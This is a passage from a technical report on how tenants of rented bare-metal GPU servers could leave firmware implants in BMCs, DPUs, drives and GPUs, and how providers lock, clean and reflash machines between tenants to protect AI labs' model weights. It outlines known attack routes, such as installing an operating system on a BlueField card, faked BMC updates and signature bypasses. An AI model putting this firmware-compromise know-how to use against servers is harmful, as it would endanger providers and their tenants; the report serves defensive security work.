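One explanation is that such attacks are rare. The tests by Nanos and colleagues partly support this, because an attacker who can read other customers' logs through a badly configured dashboard has little reason to write a firmware implant. The argument is weaker for frontier labs, whose strict isolation requirements close the easier routes and leave a well-funded attacker few options besides firmware.

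The absence of reports is limited reassurance, because people are unlikely to notice an implant. Conventional security software runs on the host, above the BMC, and InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* warns that it may detect little of what happens below. In a well-secured rental, tenants are even less likely to detect an implant because the provider blocks their access to the BMC and DPU. The provider may also miss it if it checks only the version number the BMC reports. A provider that reflashes every server could remove an implant without learning it was there.

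Providers also have commercial reasons to keep security problems quiet. Nanos and colleagues report that after SemiAnalysis published a finding about exposed network endpoints, the provider's marketing team asked twice for the sentence to be removed or reworded, saying it could damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding. A provider that discovered an implant on its own would face the same pressure, but no outside analyst would be insisting on publication.

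Better evidence would come from auditing a random sample of returned servers, using equipment that does not rely on the suspect component to read their firmware. None of the studies described here included such an audit. Even if an audit found no implants on 300 servers, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, or 20 servers in a fleet of 2,000.

Published tests show that some providers have left firmware accessible to tenants, but they do not measure how many servers carry implants.

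### The odds for a large tenant

Even a very low rate of implants can matter to an AI lab, because it rents so many machines. Suppose that 5 of a provider's 2,000 servers carry implants, a number chosen for illustration, and that the provider assigns 256 servers to a lab at random. With eight GPUs per server, the lab has rented 2,048 GPUs.

It is easiest to calculate the chance that the lab avoids all five altered servers. The provider leaves 1,744 of the 2,000 servers unassigned, and every altered server has to be among them. The first has a 1,744 in 2,000 chance of being there. The second then has a 1,743 in 1,999 chance, and so on:

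P(at least one) = 1 − (1,744/2,000 × 1,743/1,999 × 1,742/1,998 × 1,741/1,997 × 1,740/1,996) ≈ 0.496

The lab therefore has about a 50% chance of receiving at least one altered server, although only 0.25% of the fleet is affected. A customer renting a single server would have a 1 in 400 chance.

For a pool of N servers, of which k carry implants, a lab that rents n of them can use a simpler approximation:

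P(at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

This is accurate when k is small compared with the pool. It gives the same 50% here.

The length of the lease affects the result because each new assignment is another chance of getting a server with an implant. The table assumes that the provider's turnover process between tenants never removes implants, and that each assignment is random and independent of the last.

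| How the lab rents 256 servers for a year | Chance of receiving an altered server at least once |
|---|---|
| One assignment, kept all year | 50% |
| A new assignment every three months | 94% |
| A new assignment every month | More than 99.9% |

A long lease also limits how many earlier tenants have had a chance to alter the machine. Suppose 1 in 10,000 tenancies leaves an implant that survives turnover. If each of the lab's 256 servers has had 36 monthly tenants, the chance that at least one server carries an implant is about 60%. If each has had one tenant on a three-year lease, the chance is about 2.5%. However, a long lease gives an implant already on a server more time to act, unless someone checks the machine during the rental.

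A dedicated pool is a group of servers that the provider reserves for one customer. If the provider takes the servers at random from its shared fleet, the lab still faces the original 50% risk on the first day. After that, the lab can release and reuse its own machines without receiving anyone else's. If the servers are new, no earlier tenant could have altered them, but the manufacturer, the provider or someone in the supply chain could have.

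Repairs can reintroduce the risk. If 26 servers in a new dedicated pool fail during the year and the provider replaces them from the same shared fleet, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of the replacements has been altered. A lab that pays for a dedicated pool therefore needs to know where its spares come from.

Real assignments are also unlikely to be fully random. GPU servers in a cluster share a fast network, so a provider may rent out neighbouring machines together, and one malicious tenant may have altered several of them. If all five altered servers are in a block that the provider always rents out as a unit, the lab's chance of receiving any of them falls from 50% to about 13%, but if it receives one, it receives all five.

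An attacker can still fail after a lab receives an altered server, because the implant has to work with the lab's system and may need a way to send data out. But a single server can be enough to expose model weights if the lab loads a full copy onto it. Tampering with the model is another danger. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and Eclypsium in which a compromise of the infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

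## Which components keep firmware, and how a provider locks them

To leave an implant behind, a tenant must be able to write to a chip that keeps its contents without power. A GPU server has many such chips. The *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) lists 27 items of firmware for one eight-GPU server. Some are alternatives, because NVIDIA buys drives and power supplies from several makers, but others occur many times in the same machine. One model of power supply has three separate firmware versions.

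Rack-scale systems have even more components that keep firmware. In NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks, trays of switches connect the GPUs of different servers. Each switch tray has its own BMC, UEFI firmware, programmable logic and operating system, according to NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update*.

How a component receives updates is a good first indication of whether a bare-metal tenant can alter its firmware. Cisco's *Getting Started Guide* (2026) for the C885A M8, an eight-GPU server, has firmware for the BMC, UEFI, GPUs and programmable logic updated through the BMC, and firmware for the solid-state drives and BlueField-3 cards updated from the host's operating system, which a bare-metal tenant controls. On that server, a provider can protect most of the first group by keeping the tenant away from the BMC, but must rely on the drives' and cards' own locks, if they have any, to protect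 the second.

### The BMC, UEFI and option ROMs

Unless the provider closes the in-band channel, a host administrator can send the BMC new firmware, though most current BMCs check its signature. Someone who controls the BMC can also reach other parts of the machine. Moore found that the BMCs of 17 of 19 manufacturers accept a command that passes raw messages to other chips on the board, including those in power supplies, expansion cards and memory modules. A memory module loses its main contents without power, but it also has a small chip that permanently stores a description of the module for the server to read.

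UEFI keeps its code and variables in flash. The variables are small records such as the boot order, hardware settings and the list of keys that secure boot accepts. A provider can write-protect the code for the whole rental, because the tenant has no routine need to change it. Some variables have to stay writable, because an operating system normally adds a boot entry when a tenant installs it.

UEFI normally accepts a change to the secure-boot keys only if it has a valid signature, but ordinary variables can be changed without one. Signed variables are not automatically safe either, because the AI-written review of Demirkapi's talk includes them in its description of how he made an implant persist. Someone who can open the UEFI settings menu may also be able to add keys or turn secure boot off, so NICo gives each machine its own UEFI password, according to NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup*.

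An option ROM is start-up code stored on an expansion card, so reflashing the motherboard doesn't remove it. UEFI runs it on the main processors so that the server can use the card before an operating system loads. A host administrator can often use the card maker's update tool to replace it. If secure boot is on, it should block any option ROM without an accepted signature. Demirkapi's backdoors in plug-in cards used option ROMs, and they are the main public evidence that this method works on rented GPU servers.

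### Drives and network cards

A solid-state drive has its own processor and firmware, and erasing the drive leaves that firmware in place. The host normally installs firmware updates, and whether the drive requires them to be signed depends on the maker. Malicious firmware could return altered files, including parts of an operating system, or keep data that the provider believes it has erased.

Encryption protects data from compromised drive firmware only if the host encrypts the data before sending it to the drive. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a set of requirements for companies that run AI clouds, calls for self-encrypting drives. These protect the data if someone removes a drive from the building, but their own firmware handles the data unencrypted.

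A network card keeps firmware, settings and often an option ROM. It can read and write host memory directly, within the limits of the host's memory-protection settings. In an AI cluster, it also carries pieces of the models being trained. Each DGX B300 server has eight network cards for the cluster network alone, so a lab that rents 256 of these servers receives 2,048 such cards.

Whether a network card accepts only signed firmware depends on its model and settings, and signed firmware can still have flaws. Nanos and colleagues found outdated firmware on NVIDIA's ConnectX network cards at one low-rated provider. They also point to a 2025 flaw in a management interface of ConnectX and BlueField cards, which could let someone with high privileges on the machine run their own code. Every bare-metal tenant gets those privileges, while few people have them on a company's own server.

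### Programmable logic, power supplies and the TPM

Programmable logic chips (CPLDs and FPGAs) can be rewired by loading a new configuration. Servers use them for tasks such as powering on components in the right order and resetting components. The DGX B200 and Cisco's server both receive new configurations for these chips through the BMC. An altered chip could disable the server and, in principle, interfere with the chips that check other firmware.

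Power supplies on the DGX B200 also take firmware updates through the BMC. Malicious firmware there could shut the server down, but it would be poorly placed to steal data. PCIe switches and retimers are more useful to a spy because they carry unencrypted data between the processors, GPUs and cards.

The TPM stores its own firmware, as well as keys and small records for the tenant's software. Lambda's tenants can write to this storage directly. A leftover record could expose a secret or interfere with the next tenant's use of the chip, though it doesn't run on the server's processors. NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds include resetting the TPM between tenants. Altered TPM firmware would be more serious, because the chip could then sign false reports about how the server started.

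### GPU firmware

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU starts up. NVIDIA doesn't publish the full design, so they combined experiments with evidence from drivers, patents and forum posts.

The GPU's start-up firmware, called the VBIOS, is in flash memory. A memory chip attached to the GPU can store whether confidential computing is on. The GPU's identity key is in fuses that the factory burns permanently into the silicon.

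The GPU's largest control program comes from the driver on the host each time the GPU starts and doesn't stay on the GPU. A new operating system therefore brings a new copy, which reduces what an earlier tenant can leave behind.

The GPU checks a signature at each stage:

1. On boards with an external root of trust, a separate security chip checks the firmware of a small security processor inside the GPU.
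2. Permanent code in that processor checks the same firmware again.
3. The processor checks the first part of the control program that the driver supplied.
4. That first part checks the rest before running it.

The external chip also controls the flash memory and any updates to it, according to a reply on NVIDIA's developer forum that Gu and colleagues attribute to an NVIDIA engineer. A host administrator can therefore try to install a new VBIOS, but the GPU should reject any that NVIDIA hasn't signed.

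This design is stronger than a BMC that checks its own updates, because the checking starts in code that an attacker cannot rewrite. But there is little independent evidence of how well it works. Gu and colleagues' experiments focused on data moving between the processor and the GPU, not on attempts to install altered firmware, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the firmware.

No work described here has shown a persistent implant in a current NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and the closest cases involve other hardware. KitGuru's *New Nvidia GPU BIOS flashing tool allows users to bypass signature checks* reported that hobbyists who wanted to customise their own cards had defeated the VBIOS signature check on consumer GeForce models up to the RTX 20 series. The result doesn't transfer directly to the H100 or its successors, but it shows that NVIDIA's signature checks have failed before, years after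 the company introduced them.

*FAARM* (2025), a paper on Arm's Mali GPUs, describes how an attacker who has already taken over privileged system software can load altered GPU firmware because nothing checks its signature. The firmware can then copy protected data at more than 40 MB per second or change an AI model's outputs without any visible sign. The paper proposes adding signature and version checks, which take less than 2 milliseconds.

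*Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (Braun, 2025) discusses GPU firmware persistence as one of the risks of giving untrusted customers direct access to GPUs. Fly.io rented out its GPUs through virtual machines, so the problem isn't limited to bare metal.

The board that carries the GPUs may be an easier target than the GPUs themselves. On the DGX B200, it has its own root-of-trust chip, an FPGA, switches for traffic between the GPUs, and a management controller called the HMC. The HMC does some of the same work for this board that the BMC does for the whole server. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced fixes for security flaws in its HMC and BMC software (*Security Bulletin*, 2025).

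### BlueField: the default trusts the tenant

A BlueField card can work in three ways, which NVIDIA describes as follows.

| Mode | The card's own processors | Host administrator | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Inactive on BlueField-3, so the card acts as an ordinary network card | Trusted | SuperNIC models, made for cluster networks |
| DPU mode | Run the provider's network services | Trusted | DPU models |
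| DPU mode with zero trust | Run the provider's network services | Restricted | None |

In ordinary DPU mode, the card controls the host's network traffic, but the host can still manage the card. The default privilege setting lets the host modify the card's firmware, flash and global settings, according to NVIDIA's documentation for the card's BMC. The host also has a private connection, called RShim, to the card's processors. Nanos and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's standard procedure for this mode lets the host restart those processors and install a complete new operating system through RShim.

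A bare-metal tenant is the host's administrator. If a tenant uses this route to install an altered system on the card, reinstalling the host won't remove it.

That system would have a lot of power over the next tenant. According to NVIDIA, the card in NICo's design connects the host to its network, keeps tenants separate and can act as a disk controller. Lambda uses the card to present a virtual boot disk to the host. An implant on the card could alter the operating system as the host loads it, unless secure boot or another check catches the change. It could also read or redirect any network traffic that the tenant hasn't encrypted.

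Zero-trust mode restricts the host's access to the card. It can disable RShim, block firmware changes from the host, stop the host from taking ownership of the network port, and deny it access to the card's hardware counters and tracing tools. NVIDIA provides separate settings for several of these restrictions, so a provider should check each one rather than assume the mode applies them all.

Most of these restrictions take effect at once, but turning RShim off requires a power cycle, according to NVIDIA's documentation for *mlxprivhost*, the tool that sets them. A provider that changes the setting and hands over the server without a power cycle may leave the connection open.

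The host can't turn zero-trust mode off, but the card's own operating system can. If an earlier tenant has altered that system, turning on zero-trust mode doesn't remove the implant, which may be able to turn the mode off again. The provider should reinstall the card's operating system from a trusted source before turning on zero-trust mode.

Zero-trust mode also doesn't cover some network cards. NVIDIA doesn't support it in NIC mode, which is the default for BlueField-3 SuperNICs, and the restriction tool works only on BlueField devices. The DGX B200 uses ConnectX-7 cards for its cluster network, so a provider that locks that server's DPUs correctly still needs another way to protect the cluster cards. Switching a BlueField-3 SuperNIC to DPU mode would make zero trust available, but the provider would give up the lower power use and better network performance that NVIDIA attributes to NIC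 mode.

### What each component keeps

The table describes a typical GPU server before the provider applies any locks. Details vary by manufacturer.

| Component | What persists | Can the host administrator write it? | Must updates be signed? | What a compromise could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Operating system, settings, accounts | Yes, through the in-band channel | Usually, though some checks are weak | Host start-up, power, console, other components' firmware |
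| UEFI code | Start-up code | On some servers | Usually | Everything the host runs |
| UEFI variables | Boot order, settings, secure-boot keys | Many of them | Secure-boot keys only | What the host starts, and whether it checks signatures |
| Option ROMs | Start-up code on expansion cards | Often | Secure boot checks them, if it is on | Host start-up |
| GPUs | VBIOS, a few settings | Only with firmware that NVIDIA has signed | Yes | Models and data on the GPU |
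| GPU baseboard | Firmware of the HMC, switches and FPGA | Usually through the BMC | Varies by part | GPU management, traffic between GPUs |
| Network cards | Firmware, settings | Yes | Depends on the model | Cluster traffic, possibly host memory |
| DPU | Operating system, firmware, settings | Yes, in the default mode | Depends on the model and settings | Network traffic, virtual disks, separation of tenants |
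| Drives | Firmware, stored data | Yes | Depends on the maker | Stored files, including the operating system |
| Programmable logic | Chip configuration | Usually through the BMC | Varies | Power and reset signals |
| Power supplies | Firmware | Usually through the BMC | Varies | Power to the server |
| TPM | Keys, records, firmware | Keys and records | Firmware only | Stored secrets, start-up reports |

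### Closing the host's path to the BMC

The most valuable lock is on the in-band channel from the host to the BMC, because the BMC installs so much of the other firmware. On the DGX H100, the provider can let the host use all IPMI commands, limit it to some of them, or hide the interface, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Dell has a lockdown mode. OpenBMC has a filter that allows only listed commands, but Moore notes that the provider has to turn it on.

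NVIDIA's *FAQs* now state that NICo closes the channel to the BMC only on servers that support this control. NVIDIA's *Overview*, from an older version of the documentation, said without qualification that the user cannot access the BMC. A provider that runs NICo therefore still needs to check whether each server model supports the control.

Closing the IPMI channel may leave other routes open. Moore describes an older Hewlett Packard Enterprise controller with a separate channel that gives any administrator on the host full control without a password. Many servers also have an internal network link between the host and the BMC.

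Two older generations of ASPEED controller have a more serious weakness. Their built-in hardware bridges let the host read and write all of the BMC's memory and reach its flash without a BMC account. An attacker who writes to flash this way also bypasses the signature check in the normal update process. The BMC's firmware can switch the bridges off. Researchers disclosed the problem in January 2019, but manufacturers shipped affected parts for years afterwards.

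An attack on the BMC can start from other components as well as from the host. Network cards, GPUs and power supplies connect to the BMC over an internal management bus, and it requests a description from each. According to Moore, the BMC treats any device on this bus as trusted, and some of the code that reads the replies has memory errors. An attacker might therefore be able to use an altered network card to attack a BMC that the host can no longer reach. Moore presents this as a possibility, not as something seen on a rented server.

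### Separating the management network

NVIDIA requires AI clouds to put BMCs on a dedicated, restricted network that administrators can reach only through a hardened gateway server. The network can be physically separate or a virtual network on shared switches.

The separation can fail inside the server. Some BMCs have their own network port and others share one with the host. Many boards support both arrangements, and Moore found that a management command can switch between them. A tenant with enough access to the BMC could therefore move it from the protected network to the one that carries the tenant's traffic. Closing the in-band channel helps prevent this.

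Some providers put the host and its BMC on the same network from the start. NICo supports this layout for servers that have no DPU or run their DPU in NIC mode. NVIDIA warns that this layout alone doesn't isolate the BMC, so the provider has to add rules on the network switches.

A dedicated network also needs barriers between its BMCs, because an implant in one could otherwise attack the rest. Shared passwords increase this risk. NICo sets one BMC password for all the hosts at a site, though it gives each machine a different UEFI password. The IPMI standard requires BMCs to store passwords in recoverable form, so if IPMI is on, an attacker who controls one BMC may be able to read a password that works on every BMC at the site. NICo doesn't need IPMI to manage BMCs because it uses only Redfish.

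### Write protection, signatures and downgrades

Write protection blocks changes to flash, signed or unsigned. On many servers, UEFI sets the lock early in each boot, and the hardware then blocks changes to the protected area until the next restart. NVIDIA says NICo locks UEFI while a tenant has the server. On Cisco's server, the host must also be off during a UEFI update, so a tenant's running operating system can't carry one out.

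Signed updates let the provider keep installing new firmware while rejecting other people's. The check is only as good as the code that performs it, and Moore found several ways in which it fails:

- Some controllers rely on a checksum, which detects accidental damage but which an attacker can recalculate.
- One reads the key for checking signatures from a file that a user can replace.
- Others have memory errors in the code that reads an update, which an attacker can trigger before the check is complete.

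A separate root-of-trust chip avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on the firmware it checks. The DGX B200 has such chips for the BMC, UEFI and the GPU board. However, The Hacker News reported in September 2025 that two flaws in Supermicro's BMC firmware let malicious firmware get past the root of trust. *Signed and Dangerous* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) links both flaws to an earlier one that Supermicro had already fixed.

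Old firmware versions with known flaws can still pass a signature check, so providers also need downgrade protection, which stores the lowest acceptable version number and rejects anything earlier. But if a new version causes faults, the provider can't return to an earlier one.

NVIDIA's policies on firmware downgrades differ between products. For its Secure AI programme for confidential computing, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists returning Hopper GPU boards from firmware version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported", though the hardware might still accept the older version. For the DGX B200, NVIDIA documents a way to force a downgrade. This is useful for repairs, but a tenant who can log in to the BMC might use it to bring back a flaw that the provider has patched. Providers should keep forced downgrades off in normal use and test whether each component rejects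 old firmware.

### When a tenant needs a setting changed

These locks also block legitimate changes by tenants. DigitalOcean's *Can I make BIOS-level changes to bare metal GPUs?* describes a common compromise. Customers can't open the BIOS settings themselves, so they send a support ticket naming the setting they want. Staff review the request, decide whether the server needs reinstalling and schedule the work.

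DigitalOcean's example is Intel TDX, a processor feature for confidential computing. Enabling it may require a reinstall, which erases the server's local data. Customers can choose DigitalOcean's ready-made system image or try to build their own compatible kernel, the core of the operating system. If their kernel won't start, DigitalOcean usually has to reinstall the server with its image.

This mainly delays a customer with one server, but a lab with hundreds might have to interrupt a training run and rely on the provider's staff to make the same change correctly on every machine. Labs should therefore agree on UEFI settings before delivery, when there is no local data to lose.

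Locking TDX can also affect a tenant's protection from the provider. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs works only with a matching processor feature such as TDX. A tenant who wants to trust the provider less may first have to ask the provider to turn that feature on, though attestation can later confirm whether it is on.

The ticket system is still a reasonable default on shared machines. It records each change, so the provider can restore the standard settings before the next rental. Letting tenants make changes directly would be quicker, but the provider would have to find every altered setting itself.

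Locks can also delay security fixes. NICo schedules BMC and UEFI updates for healthy servers that no tenant is using. A server on a three-year lease could go a long time without these updates unless the lab and the provider agree on maintenance periods.

A frontier lab has a better case for controlling firmware directly when it rents a dedicated pool, because no other customer will receive the machines during the contract. The lab would still need to keep its own users from accessing the firmware. When the lease ends, the provider should assume that the firmware may have changed on any component the lab could write to.

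## Cleaning and reflashing a server between tenants

Locks limit what a tenant can change, but a provider can't assume that every lock held for the whole rental. Between tenants, it can find or remove any changes the locks didn't prevent. NICo, NVIDIA's open-source fleet software, is a useful example because its procedure is public and NVIDIA lists "The machine is untrustworthy" among its design principles.

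### NICo's sequence from release to reuse

According to NVIDIA's guide for operators, NICo works in this order after a tenant releases a server:

1. It restarts the host into a temporary system, where a program called Scout will do the cleaning.
2. It moves the DPU back to the provider's network and deletes the tenant's network configuration.
3. If the operator has enabled attestation, it collects the host's boot measurements.
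4. Scout erases the drives, checks a memory-overwrite setting and cleans up the InfiniBand cards.
5. NICo restarts the host through the BMC, which also applies any pending UEFI settings.
6. It compares the server's parts with the expected inventory and returns the server to the pool.

According to NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, NICo does not report a server's release as complete until the DPU confirms that it has left every tenant network. This keeps a released server from carrying the old tenant's traffic or reaching the next tenant's.

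NICo takes the boot measurements before it cleans anything, which is the right time to look for tampering because they describe the firmware the tenant left behind. But attestation is off by default, and an operator can also run it in a permissive mode, where the response to a bad result depends on site policy.

The rules for drive erasure are stricter. If an NVMe drive fails to erase, NICo keeps the server out of the pool, and the operator's checklist requires either a successful erase or an approved exception.

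In the memory step, Scout only checks that a UEFI variable requesting an overwrite is set to 1. The UEFI firmware has to do the overwriting at the next start. Operators who want more assurance can disconnect mains power completely so that the memory loses its contents. NVIDIA lists this as a manual procedure.

NICo also clears the TPM on servers whose management interface supports it. According to NVIDIA, since version 2.1 it can also change BMC and UEFI passwords while no tenant has the machine. This closes the password gap found in the Cloudborne test.

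Scout runs on the hardware it is cleaning, which limits what its results can prove. Altered UEFI firmware runs before Scout does and could interfere with it. Scout also relies on each drive's own firmware to report whether the erase worked.

An operator can also skip the whole sequence by force-deleting a server's record, which is meant to repair machines stuck in an error state. NVIDIA's *Force Deleting and Rebuilding Hosts* warns that this does no cleaning and may leave the tenant's operating system running.

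### Checking a version is not rewriting the firmware

The newer lifecycle page lists "Firmware integrity revalidation" as one of NICo's clean-up steps and refers to the operators' guide for details. The guide describes only the version match and the optional boot measurements, although the step's name suggests something stronger than a version check.

According to NVIDIA, NICo gets the version numbers from the BMC. The BMC reports its own version and those of UEFI and the network cards, so a compromised BMC could falsify several version numbers at once. An attacker might not need to falsify them, because firmware can change while its version number stays the same, as in the Cloudborne test.

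The same weakness affects automatic updates. NICo compares reported versions with an approved list and can update a server that doesn't match, according to NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates*. An implant that keeps the approved version number won't trigger an update. Automatic updates of host firmware are also off by default, so even a correctly reported mismatch may remain until someone responds. The list can include a checksum for each firmware file, but this only verifies the file NICo is about to install, not the firmware already in the server's flash.

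Operators whose site policy requires a full reflash still have to do it manually, and NVIDIA tells them to record the machine, the reason, who did the work and the evidence for returning the server to service. A provider can therefore truthfully say that it cleans servers with NICo even if it never rewrites the firmware.

NICo's clean-up sequence changes the DPU's network configuration but does not reinstall its operating system. This is reasonable if zero-trust mode kept the tenant out of the DPU for the whole rental. Otherwise, the provider has to add a reinstall.

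### OpenStack Ironic and NVIDIA's own requirements

OpenStack's *Security Overview* warns that standard cleaning in Ironic, its bare-metal software, erases the drives but does not reset the BIOS or reflash any firmware. It encourages operators to write their own firmware steps.

OpenStack's *Node cleaning* lists firmware updates for several manufacturers' servers, so the overview's statement that Ironic ships with no code for modifying firmware is out of date. These updates have a priority of zero, so Ironic skips them unless the operator changes the setting. Defaults also vary by manufacturer. On Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers that support it, Ironic resets the BIOS settings, the secure-boot keys and the BMC password by default.

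Since its 2025.2 release, Ironic has let operators replace the default cleaning steps with a fixed list called a runbook. A runbook is a convenient place to add a reflash, but using one can remove protection because Ironic does not check that it erases the drives.

NVIDIA's requirements for AI cloud providers are stricter about data than about firmware. They require cleaning, including a wipe of GPU memory, between tenants and when the provider replaces hardware. They cover "any persistent or volatile memory", which a strict reader could take to include firmware chips, but they don't mention reflashing.

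| | NICo | Ironic's defaults | NVIDIA's cloud requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | Secure erase | Erase | Cryptographic erase |
| Main memory | Checks the request to overwrite | Nothing | Wipe |
| TPM | Clears it where supported | Nothing | Reset |
| BIOS or UEFI settings | Applies pending settings | Resets them on some HPE servers | Reset |
| Firmware version | Compares with the site's default | Nothing | Not mentioned |
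| Firmware reflash | Manual, if site policy requires it | Available but off | Not mentioned |

A provider can follow any of the three columns and still repeat IBM's 2019 mistake.

### Reflashes that leave the implant in place

If a BMC installs its own updates, malicious firmware on it can skip the write and report success. The iLOBleed implant did this in iLO, the BMC in HPE's servers, in incidents that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz traced back to 2020. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* says the implant showed administrators a fake update screen when they tried to update the controller. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* explains that the implant interrupted the real update and reported the new version number.

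*DIVD-2021-00039* (Hulshof, 2021), a case file for a non-profit group that tracks vulnerabilities, notes that the attackers had not copied the latest design of iLO's web pages. This mistake exposed the tampering because a person could notice that the page looked too old for the version it displayed. Software that read only the version number would probably have logged a successful update.

The case file recommends installing the latest official firmware. This is good advice for a clean controller, but an infected one would only have appeared to install the update. Updating a clean controller also gave limited protection, because on most of these servers an attacker could first return the controller to an older, vulnerable version, according to SecurityWeek. HPE's Gen10 servers were the exception, but only if the owner had turned on an optional setting that blocks downgrades.

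iLOBleed's known victims owned their servers, and the affected controllers are old. But the method would suit a rented server well, since turnover is a predictable time for an implant to expect an update.

Signature checks can also fail. In January 2025, Supermicro patched a flaw that let someone with administrator access to the BMC install altered firmware. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported that researchers at Binarly, a firmware-security company, had bypassed the patch (CVE-2025-7937) and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). In both cases, information in the uploaded file determined what the BMC verified, so the BMC accepted altered images as correctly signed. Supermicro knew of no attacks when it published the fixes, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* (2025).

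Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, describes how Binarly bypassed both of those fixes too, and judges that the patches Supermicro released in January 2026 finally work. The repair took more than a year and three rounds of updates. A provider that had installed every update on time would still have had boards that accepted altered firmware throughout 2025. Ivanov also points out that one of the final fixes runs inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, so an attacker who already controls that system might be able to bypass it.

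A healthy BMC can still install a genuine image despite these flaws. But by turnover a tenant may already have used them, and the provider would then be relying on altered firmware to replace itself. A BMC's acceptance of an image is also weak evidence that the image is genuine, so the provider should compare the file's hash with the manufacturer's published value before uploading it.

Some reflashes fail even when no attacker interferes. Update tools often skip the reflash if the version number hasn't changed. NVIDIA's tool for updating the recovery images stored on BlueField cards does this unless the operator forces the update, according to NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning*.

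Saved settings can also survive a reflash. NICo updates Supermicro BMCs using the manufacturer's options for preserving and backing up settings. This is convenient for routine maintenance, but between tenants it could preserve malicious code, which Moore found an attacker could hide in a BMC's saved settings. A provider should reload settings from its own copy instead. If a component keeps a spare copy of its firmware, the provider has to rewrite both copies, or a later fault could restore an implant from the spare.

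### Writing firmware from outside the suspect component

A reflash is more trustworthy if something else writes the new firmware while the suspect firmware isn't running. The ways to arrange this differ mostly in which other component the provider has to trust.

One approach is to build a separate root of trust into the server. The standard reference is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-193. It recommends that a server protect its firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that happen, and recover from them quickly and securely.

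Slides published by e4ds show how one such chip, the CEC1712, works. At power-on, the chip holds the host processor in reset so that no host firmware can run. It checks its own code against a key in memory that nobody can rewrite, then uses another key to check the host's firmware in flash. It releases the processor only after these checks pass. The flash also holds backup code for recovery. Restoring a trusted backup of this kind, known as a golden image, does not rely on the damaged firmware.

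Project Cerberus, a design that Microsoft began for its own cloud servers, uses a similar chip between the processor and its flash. TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2021) includes Cerberus's procedures for power-on, start-up, updates and recovery.

These chips protect only the code they check. On the Supermicro board affected by CVE-2025-6198, the root of trust verified only the first stage of the BMC's start-up code, so Binarly's altered operating-system kernel ran normally. The board also accepted older firmware versions. A chip that restores the golden image only after a failed signature check will leave an old, flawed version in place if it is validly signed, so the provider needs a way to trigger a restore even when the check passes.

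A server may need several roots of trust. Myerson notes in *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks?* that a disk controller may need its own chain of trust to recover. A provider can't assume that a chip protecting the BMC and UEFI also protects the drives and network cards.

The recovery process for BlueField-3 cards is an example of outside control, because only the server's root of trust can start it. The card's BMC loads golden images of the UEFI and network firmware from its storage onto the card, which then fetches a full operating system over the network. The process stops with an error if the card's connection to the host isn't in reset. The card's suspect operating system is not involved, but the card's BMC stores and writes the images, so the provider has to trust that controller or restore it first. Like zero trust, the process doesn't work in NIC mode.

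The most direct method is to connect a programming device to the flash chip while the server is off. This doesn't rely on any firmware on the server, and the technician can read the old contents before overwriting them. However, at half an hour per server, reprogramming only the BMC chips in 256 servers would take a technician 128 hours, and each visit risks damaging a connector or a board. The method makes sense for servers that a provider already suspects, or for a random sample to test whether the provider's normal reflash works.

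### Reflashing every time or only on a mismatch

A provider has to decide when to reflash, and "on a mismatch" can mean two very different policies depending on what it compares.

| Policy | Would it have removed the Cloudborne change? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check versions, never reflash | No | The suspect firmware may supply the version |
| Reflash if the version is wrong | No | Same |
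| Reflash if a hash of the firmware is wrong | Yes, if something trustworthy reads the flash | Needs a reference value for every component and version |
| Reflash every time | Yes | Malicious firmware can fake the update, and each write can fail |

Comparing hashes, where possible, is the most efficient policy because it avoids needless writes. It also shows the provider when firmware has changed. A provider that reflashes every server without checking may never find out that a tenant attacked one or that a lock failed.

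If firmware has the right version number but the wrong hash, the provider should investigate before reflashing it. The provider should copy the flash contents first, because reflashing would destroy the evidence, and then check the other servers that the same tenant rented.

Few fleets can yet get a trustworthy hash from every component. Until they can, it makes sense for a provider with shared servers to force a reflash of the BMC and the DPU at every turnover, because those two have the most power over the next tenant. The provider can check the other components by comparing hashes where they support it, and reflash those that don't. Servers in a dedicated pool don't need the same treatment each time one lab moves them between its own projects.

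"Full reflash" also needs a definition. For NVIDIA's GB200 racks, a manual service procedure can cover the switch trays, BMCs, GPU boards, UEFI, drives, ConnectX cards and BlueField cards, followed by a power cycle to activate the firmware. Reflashing only the BMC and UEFI is useful, but it leaves the firmware on most of these components unchanged.

### GPU-hours lost, and servers broken

The usual objection to reflashing every time is that it takes expensive machines out of service. Suppose a lab returns 256 servers with eight GPUs each, and reflashing takes 45 minutes per server. For comparison, the default time limits for recovering a single BlueField card add up to 75 minutes, although a successful recovery may take much less.

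If the provider reflashes all the servers at once, the loss is:

256 servers × 8 GPUs × 0.75 hours = 1,536 GPU-hours

In practice a provider will work in batches. By default, NICo runs at most 16 firmware installations at a time. If each server counts as one installation, 256 servers need 16 batches and take 12 hours. The loss depends on whether the provider can rent out servers as they become ready or has to wait for the whole block, as it would if the next customer wanted one large cluster.

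| How the provider does it | Last server ready after | GPU-hours lost | Share of a one-month lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 at once | 45 minutes | 1,536 | 0.1% |
| 16 at a time, each rented out when ready | 12 hours | 13,056 | 0.9% |
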